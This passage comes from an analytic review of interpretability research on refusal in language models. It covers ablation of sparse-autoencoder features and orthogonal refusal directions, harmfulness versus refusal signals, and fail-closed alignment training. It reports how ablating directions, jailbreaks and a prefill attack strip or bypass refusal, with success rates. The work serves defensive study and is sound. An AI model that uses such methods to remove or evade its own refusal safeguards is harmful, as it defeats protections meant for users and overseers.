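Most of the features it kept were silent in the intact model. Prakash and colleagues then repeated the ablation without the silent ones, and it worked on far fewer prompts. (The counts in the fourth row follow from the published rates of 33 and 70 percent.)

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
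| Features kept, over all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Silent features among them | 1,656 | 77 |
| Prompts answered by the intact model | 4 | 71 |
| with all the kept features ablated | about 284 | about 603 |
| with only the active ones ablated | 103 | 372 |

They conclude that silent features switch on and compensate when the active ones are removed. The ablation formula implies that the silent features switch on, provided they were silent at every position. The comparison is also stronger than they suggest, because holding a silent feature at zero is the same as freezing it at its output in the intact model, so the last two rows amount to a freezing test. The ablation succeeded about 181 fewer times in Gemma and 231 fewer in Llama when the silent features were free to respond.

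It is less clear that those lost successes were refusals. Prakash and colleagues counted a success only when a classifier judged the answer harmful, so both refusals and garbled text counted as failures. Garbling is a real possibility in Llama. In the appendix to a 2025 preprint of the paper, they report that ablating the features raised Llama's prediction loss on ordinary text from 2.46 to 3.35, which more than doubles its perplexity, while removing the refusal direction left the loss at 2.46. In Gemma, ablating the features raised the loss only from 3.40 to 3.55.

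A feature might also be silent on the prompt but active while the model writes its answer, in which case ablating it would have an effect even without compensation. In the follow-up analysis, Prakash and colleagues describe ablating only the silent features and discarding the prompts on which this had no effect. If the features were silent throughout, that step would discard every prompt, so either the description is imprecise or some of the features fire during the answer.

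### What a feature at the first token can respond to

Prakash and colleagues also found that 74 percent of the silent features in Llama became active on system tokens, the fixed text that surrounds the user's message. About 97 percent of those features became active on the first token, a marker that opens every conversation.

Features that switch on at the first position can't be detecting harm in the request. Each position in these models receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the first position receives nothing from the request. With the same features ablated, its activations are identical whether the user asks about fraud or cooking. A feature that switches on there is therefore responding to the ablation.

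A feature at the first token could still act as a limited backup, because later positions can read from that token. It could add a constant amount to the log-odds of refusal on every prompt, while other components supply the part that depends on harm. If so, the same ablation should make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests when the silent features are free to activate than when they are held at zero. Alternatively, a disturbance at the first token could spread to everything that reads from it and corrupt the answer. Scoring harmless requests under both conditions would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if the experimenters counted garbled answers separately.

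The steering results offer some support for a constant push, but mostly in Gemma. Prakash and colleagues forced the silent features on at the first token and gave the models harmless requests. Gemma's output called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and with stronger steering it declared meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama produced strings such as "Meditation is a meditation is no no", which looks more like damage than refusal. However, the first token dominates only in Llama. In Gemma, the features came on over a range of tokens, and the first token had the largest share at 16 percent. Forcing a feature on also tests only what it can do at that strength, and they did not compare the results with those from random features forced on at the same place.

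The identity of the silent features also depends on the autoencoder. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30 percent of their features, so another autoencoder might divide the same activity differently. Both autoencoders they used set a feature to exactly zero unless its input passes a threshold, so a signal that rises gradually as other features are weakened would look like a switch once it crossed that threshold. Ahmad and colleagues found gradual responses when they weakened neurons in steps, and the same procedure would work here.

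### What the factorization machine learned

To find further features that interact with the first set, Prakash and colleagues fitted a factorization machine, the restricted pairwise model mentioned earlier. It predicts a label from the feature activations $x_i$:

$$\hat y = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle u_i, u_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, and $\langle u_i, u_j \rangle$, the inner product of two short vectors, is the weight of the pair $(i, j)$. With vectors of length 20, describing the pairs among a thousand features takes 20,000 numbers, instead of the 499,500 it would take to give each pair a separate weight.

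The pair weights describe which combinations of features accompany harmful prompts. They resemble the interactions defined earlier but differ from them because the fitting involved no ablation and no measurement of refusal. According to the preprint, the machine was trained to predict whether a prompt came from a harmful or a harmless dataset, and it did so with 98 percent accuracy from activations on the last four tokens.

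Correlated features show how little such weights can reveal about cause. Suppose that features A and B both have an activation of 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. The data then fix only the sum of three weights, which has to equal 1, and all of these fit perfectly:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of the pair | Apparent relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | only A matters |
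| 0 | 0 | 1 | synergy (AND) |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | redundancy (OR) |

Fitting can't learn anything about pairs that include a dormant backup, because if a feature is zero throughout the training data, every term that contains it is also zero. Features that fire only at the first token would also be missing from the data, because the machine was trained on only the last four tokens.

Prakash and colleagues ranked new features by how closely their vectors resembled those of the features already found, rather than using the pair weights directly. Ablating the top-ranked ones raised success to 57 percent in Llama and 31 percent in Gemma, compared with 43 and 12 percent for the active features of the original sets alone, so the ranking may have been useful. Success was still lower than with the full original sets, which they attribute to leaving out the redundant features. Ablating equal numbers of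 random active features produced harmful answers to no prompts in Llama and five in Gemma, but this control didn't test adding random features to the original ones.

They also ranked Llama's features by their weights in a linear classifier. Ablating the top-ranked features worked on only 101 prompts, and they infer from this that refusal features interact in a fundamentally non-linear way. But the comparison favored the factorization machine, because its ranking started from features already known to matter and the classifier's did not. A linear method with the same starting point might have done as well.

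The new features provide one real test of joint structure, and the results in Llama fit the AND pattern rather than redundancy. Of the 372 prompts on which ablating the original active features ended refusal, ablating only the new features ended it on 330, so either ablation was usually enough on its own. The activations suggest a chain in which the original features depend on the new ones. Ablating the new features switched off 12 percent of the active original ones on average and cut the activation of the rest by 81 percent. In Gemma, ablating only the new features ended refusal on 8 prompts and left the original features almost unchanged, while ablating the original features switched off all the new ones. The new features in Gemma therefore seem to depend on the original ones and contribute little to refusal.

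### Orthogonal directions can affect each other

Directions avoid the need for a learned dictionary, but they raise the question of when two of them count as separate. Perpendicular directions seem like natural candidates. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, removing the part of the stream along $v$ leaves the part along $r$ unchanged:

$$r^\top(x - v\,v^\top x) = r^\top x$$

Ablating a direction $v$ doesn't change the amount along a perpendicular direction $r$ at the point of removal, but it can change that amount in later layers. Suppose the residual stream has 2 units along $r$ and 3 along $v$, and a later layer adds the amount along $v$ to $r$. The stream ends up with 5 units along $r$ in the intact model, but only 2 when $v$ is ablated.

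In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find a second refusal direction, perpendicular to the usual one. Ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Even though the two directions are perpendicular, ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

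They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the stream at layer $l$ in the intact model and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ the stream there when the experimenter ablates $v$ throughout. The directions $r$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, r) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v)$$

The cosine between the stream and a direction is the amount of the stream along that direction divided by the stream's length. Removing $v$ shortens the stream. If $r$ is perpendicular to $v$, this shortening alone multiplies the cosine with $r$ by $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the stream's cosine with $v$ before the removal. For $c = 0.1$ the increase is only half a percent, so the condition nearly requires the amount along $r$ to stay the same. In practice, Wollschläger and colleagues penalised changes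 in the cosines over the first 90 percent of layers, so the independence is approximate.

If two directions are representationally independent, removing one doesn't change the signal along the other. Neither direction can then be a dormant backup for the other or get its signal from it, at least in the layers covered. The condition applies only to the signals themselves, so a later component may still combine them in an OR or an AND structure.

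The search produced five directions, each independent of the usual refusal direction and of those found before it. Ablating the first in Gemma 2 2B led to harmful answers on about 36 percent of test prompts, compared with 79 percent for the usual direction. Later directions tended to have weaker effects, though still much stronger than those of random directions. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the growing number of constraints made the search harder, or that the models contain only a limited number of such directions.

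Ablating several of the directions together in Gemma 2 2B worked better than ablating one. The success rate rose with each added direction, passed that of the usual direction at four, and then levelled off. Wollschläger and colleagues describe these gains as additive and take them as evidence of distinct mechanisms. But they don't compare the joint rate with the sum of the separate rates, and components that only add to one total would also produce a curve that rises and then flattens near the top.

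This search also could not have found a complete backup, because it selected directions whose ablation alone ends refusal. That excludes any direction that another signal could fully replace. The five directions therefore fit a model in which signals add up to a threshold better than one with a set of spare mechanisms. They may also be less distinct than the condition suggests. The search trained all five to reproduce the same target answers, which came from the model with its usual refusal direction ablated. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept the directions from capturing fully distinct mechanisms.

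### Harmfulness and refusal as a possible chain

Two signals that both matter may belong to one chain, in which the model first represents a request as harmful and then turns that into a decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. They explain in a post with the same title that the signals are clearest at different positions. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, group by whether the model will refuse.

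Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and had the model reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They conclude that steering along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

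The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because steering made the model give the opposite answer to the one a refusal signal would promote. The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer about a harmless request and a word that a refusal signal might promote. A reader of the post questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, and Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting refusal tokens. If so, the model would answer "No" even if its judgement had changed. Steering along the refusal direction on harmful requests would test this, because the correct answer there is "Certainly", whereas a direction that elicits refusal tokens would produce "No".

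If refusal depends on the harmfulness signal, the two should form an AND pair. Zhao and colleagues found that strengthening the harmfulness signal through steering produces refusals, which fits this dependence. But they also found that some jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong, and that models sometimes refuse requests they represent as harmless. The refusal signal must therefore have other inputs, or respond to harmfulness only in some contexts.

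*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the link between harm and refusal by patching in OLMo-3 7B, using 42 matched pairs of requests. As the patches covered more of the space in which the model represents moral content, their effect on its moral judgements kept growing, but their effect on refusal levelled off at the level reached by patching a single harm direction. This supports a path from harm to refusal, but about three quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral space. The pattern may not hold in other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal appeared to depend on broader moral content, and the sample for Qwen2.5 7B was too small to support a conclusion.

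Fine-tuning could also repair the loose link between the harmfulness and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that couples them, which should help when an attack suppresses only the refusal signal. This would not by itself create a second route to refusal, because a refusal that depends more on the harmfulness signal is also more vulnerable to the loss of that signal.

### Training a model to refuse by more than one route

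*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method meant to build in the redundancy that the other studies looked for. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed system denies access when a part breaks. In each round of training, the researchers use Wollschläger and colleagues' method to find a direction that mediates refusal in the current model. They then fine-tune the model to refuse harmful prompts while they ablate that direction and all those from earlier rounds. On harmless prompts, they ablate nothing and train the model to keep its answers close to the original ones.

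They ran ten rounds on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and kept the most robust version of each. Over six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4 to 1.6 percent. An existing method that disturbs activations during training reached 2.1 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the new method preserved more of the models' helpfulness. On average, the models complied with 88.5 percent of harmless prompts, including some that only sound alarming, compared with about 78 percent under the existing method and 95 percent before either method was applied. On Granite 4.1 8B, a more recent model, attack success fell from 46.0 to 1.9 percent.

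To check for redundancy, the researchers ablated all ten directions at once in the trained Llama 3 8B. Attack success rose only from 0 to 1 percent. They compared this with a variant whose training ablated only the newest direction in each round, so the model could rely on earlier ones again. Ablating all ten directions in that variant raised attack success to 97 percent.

The contrast shows that ablating every earlier direction during training made a large difference. It doesn't establish that the ten directions are independent routes to refusal. The last round trained the model to refuse with all ten of them missing, so the result mainly confirms that this training worked and that some other route now exists. The ten may no longer matter. Two quite different models would pass the test:

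| | Independent routes | Refusal has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | refuses | refuses |
| Ten directions ablated | refuses | refuses |
| Other route ablated, ten directions working | refuses | complies |
| Everything ablated | complies | complies |

Measuring the third row would distinguish between them, but nobody has done it. Adding the directions to harmless prompts is a partial substitute. Three of the ten reduced compliance below 10 percent when added alone, and five reduced it below 80 percent, so several can trigger refusal at the strength used. But five directions also reduced compliance below 80 percent in the variant that collapsed under ablation, so this test can't be used to distinguish a redundant model from a fragile one. A better substitute would be to patch only the parts of the activations along the ten directions, at their natural strength, from a harmful run into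 a harmless one.

The directions' natural activity suggests that the early ones still play a part. In Llama 3 8B, the first five were two to three times as active on harmful prompts as on harmless ones, and no jailbreak suppressed all five completely. The researchers think this explains why the model withstands the attacks. But the model also refuses with all ten directions ablated, so their activity can't be the only explanation. The last five were almost inactive on harmful prompts, and the researchers suggest that later rounds may have produced a non-linear mechanism that a search for directions can't detect.

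A separate test is more informative about whether refusal has moved to one new direction. The researchers extracted fresh refusal directions from four of the trained models, once by the usual subtraction and once by optimisation, and ablated each. Attack success averaged 2.5 percent, compared with 75 percent when they did the same to the original models. The highest rate was 17 percent, for an optimised direction in Llama 3 8B. If refusal had moved to a single direction that either method could find, these ablations should have ended it. The trained models must therefore refuse either through several routes or through one that isn't a direction. Ablating the fresh direction along with the ten old ones would narrow this down further.

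The trained models are also more robust to the removal of neurons, which the training never ablated. Removing neurons that matter for safety but not for general ability brought three of the four original models tested to at least 85 percent attack success with less than an 8 percent drop in benchmark accuracy. In the trained models, attack success didn't pass 85 percent until accuracy had fallen by about 19 percent. Refusal had become harder to separate from the models' other abilities. The neurons were removed in groups, so the test doesn't show which ones compensate for the loss of others.

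Routes that survive the loss of any one direction can still share a weakness. The trained Llama 3 8B kept refusing with all ten directions ablated, but when an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, it continued with harmful content in 83.5 to 87.5 percent of cases. Whatever routes it has seem to act mainly on how the answer begins, so an attack that gets past the beginning bypasses them all.
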